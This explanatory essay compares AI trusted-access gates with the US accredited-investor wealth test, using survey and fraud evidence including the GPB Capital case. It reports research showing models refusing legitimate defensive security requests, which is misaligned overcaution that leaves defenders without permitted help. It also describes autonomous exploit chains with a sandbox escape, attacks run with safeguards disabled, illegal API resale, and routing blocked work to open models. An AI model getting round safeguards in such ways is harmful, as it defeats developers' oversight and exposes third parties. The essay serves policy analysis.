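# Wealth and credential tests as gates for dangerous AI capabilities

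## What an access gate is and what wealth and credentials stand in for

An access gate is a rule that lets only people or organisations who pass a test use something risky. US securities law has one for private offerings, in which companies sell securities without the registration and disclosure required for public sales. The buyers are mostly accredited investors, who usually qualify through wealth or income. Medicine also has one, because doctors need a licence to prescribe opioids. In 2026 AI developers began to build gates too, opening their models' most dangerous abilities to users whose identity, employer or professional record they had checked. Most of these tests measure wealth or credentials, so anyone who designs or judges such a gate has to ask whether passing the test shows that a person can handle a dangerous capability safely.

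A car-hire firm has the same problem on a small scale. It wants to know whether a customer will drive carefully and return the car. It can't observe that in advance, so it checks a driving licence, a date of birth and a credit card. Each is a proxy, an easily checked trait that the firm uses in place of the one that matters. The licence stands in for skill, age for caution, and the card for the money to pay for damage. None of them has much bearing on whether the customer plans to use the car in a robbery. The firm accepts this risk because very few customers plan robberies, and the losses from one would fall mostly on other people.

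### Four traits a gate might look for

A gate might look for any of four traits in an applicant, and they come apart easily:

- **Ability to bear a loss:** the applicant can absorb the cost if things go wrong.
- **Competence:** the applicant can use the thing without causing an accident.
- **Good intent:** the applicant does not plan to harm anyone.
- **Custody:** the applicant can keep the access out of other people's hands.

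A skilled chemist may be a poisoner, and an honest, brilliant programmer may leave a password in a public code file. The table lists what four common proxies could plausibly indicate about each trait. It does not yet account for evidence of how well they indicate it.

| Proxy | Ability to bear a loss | Competence | Good intent | Custody |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wealth | Strong, up to the size of the fortune | Weak: some people earn wealth through skill, others inherit it | Weak: a rich person has more to lose if caught | Weak: money can buy good security |
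| Professional licence | None | Good, within the field and as of the exam date | Some, if the licensing body checks records and can revoke | Little |
| Employer | Some: the organisation can pay damages | Some: it hires for skill | Some, if it vets and supervises staff | Good if it controls accounts and devices, though more people can leak |
| Identity check | None | None | None directly, but a known person is easier to punish | Some, at the moment of sign-up |

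The other rows in the table depend on the identity check, even though it looks like the weakest. A licence is useless as evidence if the applicant has borrowed it from someone else.

Access gates in use usually combine several proxies. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, which loosens safeguards on the company's Claude models for security professionals, is one example. Organisations that want its tier for offensive testing must verify their identity. Depending on the kind of applicant, they may also submit professional certifications, which relate to competence. They attest that they run background checks, which relate to intent, and that they use hardened logins and replace access keys often, which relates to custody. Applicants need a paid account, but they do not have to prove that they could bear a loss.

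The affiliation check in the employer row can become a test of the institution's wealth. Carter and Butchello (2026), in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, propose checks that start with an institutional email address and progress to documents about a specific project. They warn that measures of legitimacy often favour users at rich, established institutions over those at newer or poorer ones, particularly in the Global South.

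Custody is the easiest of the four to forget. In November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the agency attributed the attackers' lower costs largely to ready-made hacking frameworks combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". An API lets software send requests to a model, and a reseller sells that access to strangers. The NCSC was describing model access in general, not vetted accounts in particular, but resale would work for those too. Once an account has changed hands, nothing the developer learned about its original holder applies to the person using it.

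### Harm to oneself and harm to others

Much of the trouble with borrowing tests from finance arises because investor rules mainly protect the person they admit, while a gate on a dangerous capability protects everyone else.

If a dentist puts $100,000 into a private offering and loses it all, the loss falls on the dentist, whose other savings soften it. In this case, wealth is close to being the trait that matters, not just a proxy for it. But if the same dentist gets an AI system that can break into company networks, and it ends up attacking a hospital two hundred miles away, the dentist's savings don't help the patients, beyond whatever a court might recover for them years later.

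Competence also means something different for AI access than for investing. An investor who understands balance sheets is safer, while an AI user who understands networks is less likely to cause an accident but more dangerous if they intend harm. An exam in penetration testing (breaking into systems with the owner's permission to find security flaws) screens out unskilled users but admits skilled ones, including any criminals who take it.

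A proxy that works tolerably on people who have no reason to fake it can fail badly against people who do. Someone who exaggerates their income to get into a private offering mostly risks their own money, although the seller may be glad to overlook the lie. Someone who wants an attack tool has a strong reason to acquire whatever the gate checks for, and could do so by registering a company and letting it age or by stealing an approved account.

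A single mistake can also do more harm at a gate on a dangerous capability than under an investor rule. If an investor rule lets in one unsuitable person, roughly one person loses money, so a rule that is right most of the time may be good enough. One attacker can hurt thousands of people, so a gate on a dangerous capability can fail even if it classifies nearly everyone correctly.

Wealth may still make people careful, because a person or company with assets is worth suing and has something to lose. A licence that a board can revoke works the same way. This deterrent works best against carelessness by people who expect others to trace the damage back to them. It is weaker when an attacker expects to stay hidden, and it has no further effect once the damage exceeds what the attacker owns.

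### False admissions, false refusals and the likelihood ratio

A gate can make a false admission, which lets in someone who will cause the harm the gate is meant to prevent, or a false refusal, which keeps out someone who would have used the access legitimately. Counting only one kind of error is misleading, because a gate that admits nobody makes no false admissions but refuses every legitimate user.

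The likelihood ratio is the share of harmful applicants who pass the test divided by the share of legitimate applicants who pass.

Suppose 1,000 people apply and 10 of them would cause harm. The test passes 4 of the 10 harmful applicants (40%) and 792 of the 990 legitimate ones (80%), which makes 4 false admissions and 198 false refusals. The likelihood ratio is 0.40 / 0.80 = 0.5, so the odds that a person is harmful halve, from 1:99 among all applicants to 1:198 among those admitted.

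If the test instead passes 80% of both groups, it still turns away 198 legitimate people. But its likelihood ratio is now 1, so harmful users make up 1% of those admitted, the same share as among applicants. It stops 2 of the 10 harmful applicants, as many as a lottery that rejected one applicant in five would stop on average.

The ratio can exceed 1, for instance when attackers prepare their applications more carefully than honest people do. Attackers then make up a larger share of the people admitted than of the people who applied.

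The ratio depends on both the test and the harm. A wealth test could have a low ratio for investors whom a loss would ruin and a ratio near 1 for users who would attack a hospital, so a good record at keeping out the first group is no evidence that it would keep out the second.

### What "dangerous capability" means now

The abilities at issue are dual-use, meaning they serve both defense and attack. In cyber security, the central one is finding flaws in software. Defenders and attackers do much the same work to find a flaw, but defenders then repair it, while attackers use it to break in.

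OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 as its first model at the level it labels "Critical" for cyber security. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) places a model at that level if it can find and build working exploits for previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention. A model also qualifies if it can devise and carry out a novel attack on a hardened target from start to finish, given only a high-level goal. In one of the company's expert-led assessments, Astra built a chain of exploits that took effect when a browser opened a web file, escaped the browser's protective sandbox and ran commands on the computer itself.

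The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, followed with an outside measurement on 1 December 2026. AISI builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete one, carrying out all 32 steps of an attack on a small, weakly defended company network in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI estimated that the same attack would take human experts 20 hours. The December range, Zero Energy, was much harder. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a network with stronger security controls and no way in planted by its designers, so a model had to find one itself.

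Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs on AISI's cyber range and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median success took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and $168 of model usage, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. AISI had spent five months designing, building and securing the range.

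Some of the conditions favoured the models. No human team was defending the network, and a set-up error gave the models extra starting access. AISI had also switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the result does not show what an ordinary customer can do. Geo News reported in *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) that AISI still regards the figures as "a floor, not a ceiling", because the models carried out original security research of a kind it had not seen from a model before.

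The safeguards-off condition is the informative one for designing a gate because it gives an idea of what the safeguards prevent, although approved users do not get a model with every restriction removed. At $168 for a network like this one, wealth is no barrier to an attacker. Skill is also less of a barrier, because a model that works without guidance supplies much of it. A competence test then screens for something a malicious applicant may no longer need, so more depends on intent and custody.

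Biology has a similar dual-use problem. A tool that predicts how deadly an emerging virus is, or how easily it spreads, can guide vaccine development, but Carter and Butchello point out that a malicious user could use it to design a more harmful variant. They sort biological AI tools into four risk levels and reserve the highest for cases such as a model trained on the genomes of dangerous pathogens and then validated with new laboratory data. They think many tools add little risk.

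In biology, someone still has to make the designed pathogen in a laboratory, whereas in the cyber case the Astra models carried out the simulated break-in themselves. The evidence on biology is also weaker, because Carter and Butchello work from misuse scenarios and expert interviews, and they say that the field has no settled way to evaluate such capabilities.

### Why developers block requests and defenders want the blocks loosened

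Developers use several layers of safeguards against dangerous requests. OpenAI, for example, trains its models to refuse, runs classifiers (programs that flag suspicious exchanges) alongside them, and looks for abuse afterwards. Defenders want these safeguards loosened because defensive work often looks like an attack.

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, ran into this in July 2026 when an autonomous AI agent broke into part of its systems. To analyse a log of more than 17,000 events, its staff had to submit real attack commands to a model. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), they first tried commercial models, which blocked the requests, and then finished the job with an open-weight model, which they could download and run on their own machines. The company's chief executive told Fortune (2026) that open models let defenders work "without asking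 anyone's permission". Hugging Face has a business interest in open models, but its disclosure also says the episode is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models.

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) measures how often models refuse defenders' requests. It uses 2,390 requests from a US competition in which student teams defend live systems against professional attackers, so every request was legitimate. The models refused 12.2% of them, counting evasive and watered-down answers as refusals. They refused 43.8% of requests about system hardening, the work of closing off weak points. Because the data include no requests from attackers, these false-refusal rates aren't enough to calculate a likelihood ratio. The models date from 2024, so the percentages may not hold for current ones, though OpenAI warned in September 2026 that Astra's safety checks could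 still stop legitimate defensive work.

Campbell and colleagues found that models refused requests more often when the student mentioned being authorised, for instance by writing that they were on the defending team (21.8%, against 11.6% for other requests). When the researchers reworded those requests to remove the claim, refusals fell to 13.7%. They suggest that the models had learned to treat such claims as a trick, since attackers make them too. Anyone can type such a claim, and a model can't check it from inside the conversation.

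A trusted access programme moves the check outside the conversation. The developer examines the applicant first, then loosens the safeguards for that account or offers it a restricted model. *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) describes the premise of OpenAI's own programme as broad access for defenders that "should scale with trust, validation, and safeguards". The developer then uses proxies like those in the table to judge how much trust an applicant has earned.

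## The wealth test: how the accredited-investor rule works and whom it admits

The United States has used wealth to decide who can buy into most private offerings since 1982. That year the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the country's securities markets, adopted Regulation D, a set of rules for such offerings that defines "accredited investor". According to the Congressional Research Service's *Accredited Investor Definition and Private Securities Markets*, companies raised roughly $4.5 trillion through private offerings in the year to June 2022, several times as much as through public ones.

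### From "fend for themselves" to a dollar figure

The Securities Act of 1933 requires companies to register securities they sell to the public and to disclose the facts a buyer needs to judge them. The Act exempts sales that involve no public offering but does not define the term. The Supreme Court considered what the term meant in *SEC v. Ralston Purina* (1953). Ralston Purina, a maker of animal feed and breakfast cereal, had sold unregistered shares to its employees. It argued that the sale was private because it had offered shares only to "key" staff, a group that included clerks and foremen.

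The Court ruled against the company. It held that the exemption depends on whether the buyers need the Act's protection, and that people who can "fend for themselves" do not. An executive who already had access to the information that registration would disclose might meet that standard, but the company had not shown that its employees had such access.

The Court's test goes straight to the trait that matters, which makes it awkward to use. A seller has to judge every buyer, and may learn only in court that it judged wrongly. Regulation D lets sellers rely on figures instead. Carman, Chin and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Accredited Investors and Private Market Securities Ownership*, set out the financial tests. A person needs to meet only one:

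- **Net worth:** over $1 million, alone or with a spouse, not counting the main home.
- **Individual income:** over $200,000 in each of the past two years, with a reasonable expectation of the same this year.
- **Joint income:** over $300,000 with a spouse or partner, on the same terms.

Certain professional licences have also qualified people since 2020.

Regulators have traditionally associated the ability to fend for oneself with financial sophistication, the ability to bear a loss, and access to information, according to the law-firm blog Cooley PubCo's account of the SEC staff's 2023 review of the definition. Of the three, wealth comes closest to measuring the ability to bear a loss, but the income tests measure even that loosely. A young surgeon who has earned $210,000 a year for two years and still owes $300,000 in student loans can qualify with a negative net worth. Regulation D also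 does not limit how much of their money accredited investors can put into one offering.

### How sellers check an investor's status

The seller is responsible for checking whether buyers qualify, though it has a financial interest in accepting them. Cooley PubCo notes that the definition covers anyone who meets one of the tests or who the seller "reasonably believes" meets one. How much checking the seller must do depends on which of two rules it uses.

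Under Rule 506(b), the seller cannot advertise the offering. Buyers usually state their own status on a questionnaire, and the seller can generally rely on the answers unless it has reason to doubt them. The rule also admits a limited number of buyers who are not accredited but know enough about finance to evaluate the investment, which preserves part of the Court's original test. Sellers rarely use this option, which requires them to disclose more. SEC staff estimated that only about 27,900 (0.3%) of the 9.6 million investors in Regulation D offerings begun between 2009 and 2022 were not accredited.

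Under Rule 506(c), the seller can advertise but can sell only to accredited investors, and must take reasonable steps to verify their status. It might confirm income from tax forms, confirm net worth from bank statements and a credit report, or rely on a letter from the buyer's lawyer or accountant. In March 2025 SEC staff accepted an easier method, in which a high minimum investment serves as evidence of wealth. For this method, the buyer must also state in writing that they are accredited and that nobody else is financing the purchase, and the seller must not know of anything that contradicts this.

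The reasoning is that few people without wealth could pay such a sum. But the seller can't tell from the payment whether it is a small part of a fortune or someone's entire savings, so the method is least reliable for the buyers who most need protection.

### How a fixed threshold drifts

The SEC has never adjusted the $1 million net-worth and $200,000 income thresholds for inflation. In 1983 about 1.51 million households (1.8%) qualified. By 2022, 24.3 million (18.5%) did. ThinkAdvisor's *Why the Pool of Accredited Investors Keeps Growing* (2023) reports the SEC staff's calculation that, adjusted for inflation, the 2022 thresholds would have been $3,037,840 in net worth or $607,568 in individual income. At those levels about 6.5% of households would have qualified.

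By that estimate, inflation explains about 12 of the 17 percentage points by which the share grew. Real growth in incomes and wealth probably explains much of the rest. The joint-income test, which the law firm Ballard Spahr (2024) dates to 1988, also raised the share. In 2011 the SEC stopped counting the value of the main home, which held the share down.

SEC staff expect about 30% of households to qualify by 2032 if the thresholds don't change. *How Many Accredited Investors Are There in America?* (PK, 2026), a more recent post on a personal-finance blog, estimates from the Federal Reserve's 2025 household survey that 17.5% qualify. This isn't directly comparable with the SEC staff's 18.5%, because the staff counted a household's whole income toward the individual test, whereas PK tried to split it between spouses. PK's estimate from the 2022 survey was 14.8%, so the share seems to be rising,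 although small changes in PK's method account for a little of the increase.

When the SEC amended the definition in 2020, it asked whether to make a one-time adjustment for inflation, received mixed comments and left the thresholds unchanged. In 2022, its small-business advisory committee recommended keeping the current thresholds but considering indexing them to inflation from then on, which would slow growth in the pool of eligible investors without removing anyone who already qualified.

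The SEC's *Performance-Based Investment Advisory Fees* (2026) describes a related wealth test, under which advisers can charge fees tied to investment performance if the customer has enough money to be a "qualified client". The Dodd-Frank Act, the financial reform law of 2010, requires the SEC to adjust the thresholds for inflation every five years. Dinsmore's *SEC Raises Qualified Client Threshold* puts them at $2.7 million in net worth or $1.4 million under the adviser's management from 29 June 2026. Someone with $1.2 million can therefore buy into a private offering but does not count as a qualified client.

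That difference may not last. *SEC Takes Two-Track Approach to Private Assets* (Hunter, 2026) describes a September proposal to let advisers charge performance fees to any accredited investor. If the SEC adopts it, the fixed accredited-investor threshold will also apply to these fees.

### Retirement savings that count as wealth

Some of the wealth that qualifies people as accredited investors is money they will need to live on. When the SEC set the test, more workers had professionally managed pensions. Many now manage their own retirement accounts, and the balances count toward net worth. In their 2023 review, SEC staff noted that these people may have little investing experience and no professional adviser.

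Carman and colleagues asked people whether their household would still have $1 million without counting the main home or retirement accounts. On that basis, the share of individuals who qualified by any route fell from 12.6% to 9.4%, so about a quarter of accredited investors qualify only because of retirement savings. The 2023 staff review found a similar effect among households, with the share passing the net-worth test falling from 12.5% to 8.8%.

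A retired shop manager of 67 with $1.05 million in a retirement account and little else qualifies on the same terms as a 35-year-old lawyer with $1.05 million in spare cash. But the retiree has no working years left to recover from a loss. In the survey, 45% of accredited investors were 60 or older.

### How much accredited investors know

Forty years after adopting the wealth test, the SEC could not say how many of the people the test admitted would meet the Supreme Court's standard. In the 2023 review, its staff acknowledged that they had limited information about accredited investors' financial sophistication, which made it hard to judge how well wealth indicates it. They had worked mainly from Form D, a notice companies file about a private offering. They also did not know how often investors received the information they needed to assess a risk, or whether richer investors could bargain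 for more.

Carman and colleagues, most of them SEC economists, published some of the missing evidence in June 2025. They used THRIVE, a nationally representative panel that answers repeated surveys for the SEC. In January 2024 they invited 7,500 members and received 6,392 complete responses, which they weighted to match the US population. Respondents answered "yes", "no" or "don't know" to six questions about their income, net worth and licences. The researchers linked these answers to scores from knowledge quizzes that the panel had taken in October 2023.

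They found that 12.6% of individuals qualified as accredited investors. Of the population, 9.7% qualified by net worth, 2.8% by individual income, 2.8% by joint income and 1.7% by holding a licence. These figures overlap because a quarter of accredited investors met more than one test. The total is lower than the 18.5% in the staff review partly because it counts people instead of households. For example, a household of four people who each earn $75,000 can look accredited even though none of them qualifies alone.

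The researchers compared accredited investors with non-accredited investors, who own some investment such as a retirement account, and with people who own no investments. One quiz had 11 true-or-false statements about mutual funds, which pool many people's money to buy shares or bonds. A second tested financial literacy with three questions on interest, inflation and risk, and a third tested numeracy with three questions on probability. The table's final column gives the gap in standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores vary within a group.

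| Quiz | Accredited investors | Non-accredited investors | People with no investments | Gap between the two investor groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual-fund knowledge (0–11) | 5.93 | 3.73 | 2.33 | 0.8 standard deviations |
| Financial literacy (0–3) | 2.47 | 2.09 | 1.33 | 0.4 standard deviations |
| Numeracy (0–3) | 1.60 | 1.37 | 1.14 | 0.2 standard deviations |

All three gaps between the investor groups are statistically significant, but the scores overlap a great deal. On fund knowledge, the average non-accredited investor scores 2.20 points below the average accredited investor. That is 0.77 of the standard deviation among accredited investors, which is 2.84 points. If the scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), about 22% of accredited investors score below the non-accredited average. By the same method, about one in five non-accredited investors score above the accredited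 average.

The same approximation gives a rough likelihood ratio for a gate meant to keep out investors who score below 3.73, the non-accredited average. About 193 of the survey's 881 accredited investors would fall below that line, as would about 2,080 of its 4,160 non-accredited investors. The wealth test would then pass about 193 of the 2,273 less knowledgeable investors (8.5%) and 688 of the 2,768 more knowledgeable ones (25%). The likelihood ratio is 0.085 / 0.25, or about 0.34, so the test does sort people by knowledge, but it also refuses three-quarters of the more knowledgeable group.

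The quiz behind these calculations may exaggerate the difference. Because "don't know" counted as wrong, someone who guessed at every statement about funds would average 5.5, close to the accredited investors' score. Wealthier people may have done better partly because they were more willing to guess.

Reporting errors could have the opposite effect. The 1.7% who said they held a qualifying licence would amount to more than four million adults, while the industry counts that Carman and colleagues cite total about one million. Some of the survey's "accredited" investors are therefore probably not accredited. If they know less than real licence holders, the survey understates how much accredited investors know.

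A larger problem is that the quizzes covered everyone eligible to buy private securities, but only 4.3% of accredited investors said they owned any. The few who buy might know more than the rest, or just be more confident. Knowledge of mutual funds is also an imperfect measure of someone's ability to judge private companies, which disclose much less.

Accredited investors can make up for some gaps in knowledge by paying for help. In the survey, 45.3% of them used a financial professional for investment decisions, compared with 19.0% of non-accredited investors. But accredited investors were also more likely to say that someone had talked them into an investment by promising high or guaranteed returns. Overall, wealth is a moderate guide to what a group of investors knows about funds, but a poor guide to their numeracy or to any individual applicant.

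### Too many naive investors, or too few able ones

State securities regulators worry most about people who pass the test but cannot protect themselves. In 2020, their association, the North American Securities Administrators Association (NASAA), urged the SEC not to widen access to risky private offerings without more protection, and was particularly concerned about older people living on retirement savings, according to the magazine Financial Advisor. NASAA also recommended indexing the thresholds and leaving retirement assets out of the calculation, according to The DI Wire's *SEC Staff Report Says Accredited Investor Population Has Grown 16x Since 1982*.

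The state regulators do not defend wealth as a good measure of sophistication. In a letter to Congress, NASAA (2025) agreed that the SEC should amend the definition and generally supported letting people qualify through more kinds of credentials.

Others, including some who commented on the SEC's 2020 amendments, object that the test shuts out capable people who are not rich. Some of these commenters added that fixed national thresholds may disadvantage people in certain regions or groups that have faced discrimination. Jay Clayton, then the SEC's chairman, criticised the "binary approach" of judging people only by income or net worth when the SEC (2019) proposed the amendments.

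In July 2026, Representative Downing sponsored a House bill that would open private offerings to people who have a continuing relationship with a regulated adviser. Downing told AltsWire that the accredited-investor rule creates "a self-reinforcing barrier", because people need wealth to reach investments that could build wealth. *Robinhood CEO Advocates On Behalf Of Accredited Investor Expansion, Exam* (Alois, 2026) reports that Vlad Tenev is also pushing for wider access, which could bring customers to his company's trading app.

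The survey offers some support to both sides, but knowledge is not the only consideration. An accountant with $80,000 in savings may understand an offering perfectly and still be unable to afford the loss if it fails. The SEC also cannot answer both complaints by moving the threshold, because raising it would exclude more informed people and lowering it would admit more uninformed ones.

### What the SEC proposed in 2026

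On 30 September 2026 the SEC (2026) asked for public comment on letting people qualify through more professional credentials or a new investor exam. Comments were due within 60 days of official publication, and Alois still described the change as forthcoming on 30 November. The INVEST Act, a package of bills that includes similar ways to qualify, was pending in the Senate when AltsWire reported on Downing's bill.

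The SEC did not propose changing the wealth thresholds. The new routes would admit some of the knowledgeable people whom the wealth test now excludes, but everyone who qualifies through wealth would still qualify. That includes people who reach $1 million only by counting their retirement savings, and inflation would keep adding to their number.

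## Fraud and losses among investors who passed the wealth test

The SEC economists' survey suggests that people who pass the wealth test are easier than others to talk into a bad investment, so wealth may not be a good sign of judgement. Carman and colleagues asked whether anyone had ever convinced respondents to invest money "by promising a high or guaranteed rate of return", a common feature of fraudulent pitches. Among accredited investors, 16.6% said yes, compared with 10.1% of non-accredited investors and 5.8% of people with no investments.

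These figures give a rough likelihood ratio for a gate meant to keep out investors who fall for such promises. About 146 of the survey's 881 accredited investors said yes, as did about 420 of its 4,160 non-accredited investors. The wealth test therefore passes 26% of the investors who said yes (146 of 566) and 16% of those who said no (735 of 4,475). The ratio is about 1.6, which is worse than the ratio of 1 a lottery would give. The same method gave about 0.34 for a gate meant to keep out investors who know little about funds. Accredited investors seem to know more about investing but also to say yes more often to a doubtful offer.

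### What the survey question captures

Carman and colleagues left the word "fraud" out of the question because people are reluctant to report that they invested in a fraud, but the wording also covers honest products. A certificate of deposit, a fixed-term bank savings product, pays a guaranteed return, so someone who bought one on a bank clerk's advice could truthfully answer yes. A yes also doesn't show that the investment lost money. Other errors would make the figures too low, since some victims keep quiet and others have not yet found out that they were defrauded.

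Accredited investors in the survey also tended to be older, so they had had more time to encounter a persuasive salesperson. The question covers a respondent's whole life, and 45% of accredited investors were 60 or older, compared with 31.7% of non-accredited investors. The percentages for that question are not adjusted for age, how often sellers approached each group, or how much money each group had to invest.

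Private offerings probably explain few of the yes answers. Only 4.3% of accredited investors reported owning private securities, and even if all of them had said yes, they would make up only about a quarter of the accredited investors who said yes. Some respondents may have owned private securities in the past, for instance in a company that has since failed, but most of the investments behind the yes answers were probably open to anyone. The result is therefore better evidence about accredited investors than about private offerings.

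### Who loses money to investment fraud

Surveys also find that victims of investment fraud tend to be better off. In 2010 AARP, an advocacy group for older Americans, commissioned interviews with 723 fraud victims and 1,509 members of the general population. Victims of investment fraud were more likely than the general population to be male, be married, have attended college and earn $50,000 or more. Victims of lottery fraud were more likely to be single and less likely to have a college education or earn that much. Combining all types of fraud in one figure can therefore hide a link between income and investment fraud.

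Investors are richer than the general population, so it is fairer to compare fraud victims with other investors. *Profiling Victims of Investment Fraud* (Deliema, Shadel and colleagues, 2020) compared 214 victims with 813 general investors, using a telephone survey. The victims were older and more often male. They traded shares more often and bought more investments through unsolicited calls, emails, television advertisements and free-lunch seminars.

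AARP gives percentages from what appears to be the same survey, which interviewers carried out in August and September 2016:

| Response | Known fraud victims | General investors |
|---|---|---|
| Receives at least one investment sales call a month | 58% | 32% |
| Makes five or more investment decisions a year | 42% | 11% |
| Counts acquiring money among life's most important achievements | 60% | 41% |
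| Believes unregulated investments often bring the best returns | 48% | 30% |

The belief that unregulated investments are more profitable is the most relevant to the wealth test, because passing the test gives investors access to offerings with much less regulation. People who hold this belief are poor candidates for that access, and asking about their income or net worth won't identify them.

AARP found the victims in a database of people known to have lost money and surveyed them after the fraud, so some of the extra sales calls may have come because sellers had marked them as willing buyers. Victims who never reported a loss may also differ from those in the database.

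Financial knowledge does not seem to protect people much from investment fraud. *Understanding and Combating Investment Fraud* (Kieffer and Mottola, 2016) cites several studies that found victims had higher financial literacy than other people. One possible reason is that people who know a little about finance overrate their ability to spot a fraud. The paper notes that researchers had linked overconfidence to fraud but had not shown that it explains why victims had higher financial literacy.

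Fraud victims' traits are not consistent enough to use for screening. DeLiema et al. (2018) used the Health and Retirement Study, a long-running survey of older Americans, and found no single trait that reliably predicted who would be a victim of financial fraud in all three years studied (2008, 2010 and 2012).

### What enforcement records can and cannot count

Fraudulent Regulation D securities, which are sold in private offerings, are among the most common products behind state regulators' enforcement actions, according to a paper by McCann et al. from a securities consultancy. This ranking doesn't show how likely an accredited investor is to encounter fraud, because it leaves out the number of honest offerings and the amount of money in them.

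The market for private offerings is so large that it could contain dozens of frauds like GPB Capital and still be mostly honest. GPB, one of the best-known recent frauds in this market, raised about $1.8 billion over five years, equal to 0.04% of the $4.5 trillion that private offerings raised in the year to June 2022 alone.

Enforcement records also omit undiscovered fraud, and private offerings get little routine checking. When state regulators took action against GPB, Lisa Hopkins, president of their association, said that no federal or state process existed for reviewing deals in this market (NASAA, 2021). The records are therefore better evidence of how qualified investors lose money than of how often they do.

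### What GPB Capital's investors relied on

David Gentile, an accountant, founded GPB Capital in New York in 2013. Its funds bought car dealerships and other businesses. Jeffry Schneider, a broker, marketed the funds through his company, Ascendant Capital. NASAA described the funds as targeted only at accredited investors.

Official totals differ because each case covered different funds. The New Jersey Attorney General (2021) counted more than $1.8 billion from about 17,000 investors in eight funds. The SEC (2021), which brought its own civil case, counted over $1.7 billion. The criminal case covered three funds, which raised about $1.6 billion from more than 10,000 people. A federal jury convicted Gentile and Schneider of fraud in August 2024. In May 2025 a judge sentenced Gentile to seven years in prison and Schneider to six, according to *Former Private Equity Executives Sentenced to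 Prison*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Eastern District of New York.

GPB promised investors monthly payments at a rate of 8% a year, or about $667 a month on $100,000, and told them that profits from the businesses covered the payments. When profits fell short, it made up the difference with about $100 million of the investors' own capital. Investors could not tell from a payment whether a dealership had earned the money or another investor had just put it in, so regular payments made the business seem sound.

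Gentile and Schneider also falsified the audited accounts of two funds, so even an investor who requested the accounts and understood every line would have been misled. They had Jeffrey Lash, who ran dealerships for the funds, sign back-dated guarantees to cover shortfalls in profit. The two funds then booked the guarantees as income in their accounts for 2014 and 2015. The funds raised about $1 billion after that.

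Most buyers also invested through a financial professional. InvestmentNews' *SEC, Feds charge senior GPB executives with fraud* (2021) reports that more than 60 broker-dealers sold GPB's funds and charged commissions of up to 8%. The Massachusetts Securities Division (2020) alleged that Gentile offered financial professionals high commissions as part of a strategy to attract investors nationwide. The advisers who were supposed to make up for what investors didn't know often earned more if their clients bought.

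GPB also used Gentile's credentials in its marketing. According to the New Jersey complaint, it told investors that Gentile had advised on, structured or financed over $1 billion of deals as an accountant. Gentile had never managed an investment fund, and admitted under oath to being "a novice". Many people find such claims persuasive even without evidence. Kieffer and Mottola cite a survey in which 29% of Americans aged 40 and over found a pitch appealing if it called the seller a highly regarded and profitable firm.

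A background check on Schneider could have helped investors. According to the New Jersey complaint, Schneider had worked for 12 broker-dealers, drawn eight customer complaints unrelated to GPB and served a 90-day suspension in 2004. Schneider had also helped to create a fund with Allen Stanford, who later went to prison for a $7 billion Ponzi scheme, which used new investors' money to pay earlier ones. Schneider's fund was not accused of wrongdoing. Investors can look up a broker's background on BrokerCheck, a database run by FINRA, the brokers' oversight body. But Schneider had no formal title at GPB, and GPB did not tell investors about this record, so they first had to find out whose name to search for.

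Another warning sign came later, when the funds issued no audited accounts after 2016 but kept selling into 2018. To notice this, an investor needed persistence and some idea of what a fund should provide, and a net worth of $1 million is weak evidence of either.

President Trump commuted Gentile's sentence in November 2025, days after Gentile reported to prison. *Trump commutes 7-year prison sentence for private equity exec* (Boak, 2025) reports a White House official's argument that GPB had told investors in 2015 that their capital might be used to pay other investors. The jury had convicted Gentile anyway. If the official is right, people who invested after that either missed the warning or accepted it. If the warning was too vague to help, they lacked the information that the Supreme Court expected such buyers to have. Either way, there is little reason to think the wealth test selected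 people who could protect themselves.

The test also made the scheme easier to run. The South Carolina Attorney General (2021) alleged that the people behind GPB used Regulation D because it exposed their funds to less oversight. The exemption is based on the assumption that buyers who pass the test need less protection, which gives dishonest sellers a reason to prefer them. A test that removes safeguards for everyone who passes has to be more accurate than one that leaves them in place.

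### Easier to fool, or approached more often?

Richer people have more to steal, so fraudsters may approach them more often. If so, even if accredited investors judge each pitch as well as anyone else, or better, more of them could still be defrauded because they hear more pitches.

Kieffer and Mottola offer the most direct test of this objection. They analysed survey answers from 1,573 Americans aged 40 and over. The survey asked which of nine kinds of investment offer that are often fraudulent, including oil-and-gas schemes and free-meal seminars, people had received. About 10% said they had lost a significant amount of money by investing.

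The researchers then compared the odds of such a loss in households with incomes of at least $50,000 with the odds in poorer households. An odds ratio of 1 in the table means the odds were equal in both groups.

| What the comparison adjusts for | Odds ratio for the higher-income group |
|---|---|
| Age, sex, education and other demographic traits | 1.58 |
| The same, plus financial literacy, attitude to risk, debt and trouble spotting warning signs | 1.20 |
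| The same, plus the number of kinds of suspect offer received | 1.05 |

Income makes almost no difference once the researchers adjust for the offers people received. Each further kind of offer raised the odds of a loss by about 85%, and contact with sellers was the strongest predictor in the study. This is good support for the exposure objection, but most of the drop in income's estimated effect comes earlier, when the researchers adjust for knowledge and attitudes. Richer people in this sample seem to lose more often partly because they hear more pitches and partly because they are more willing to take risks or know more about finance.

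The final estimate is also imprecise. Its published standard error implies a 95% confidence interval of about 0.7 to 1.6, so richer people could be noticeably better or worse at resisting a pitch. The $50,000 cutoff is far below the accredited-investor thresholds, so it puts a nurse and a multimillionaire in the same group.

The number of offers a person receives may also depend on their judgement. Someone who stays on the line with salespeople, or who has already lost money to one, may get more offers as a result. Adjusting for the number of offers would then remove some of the difference in judgement that the comparison is supposed to find.

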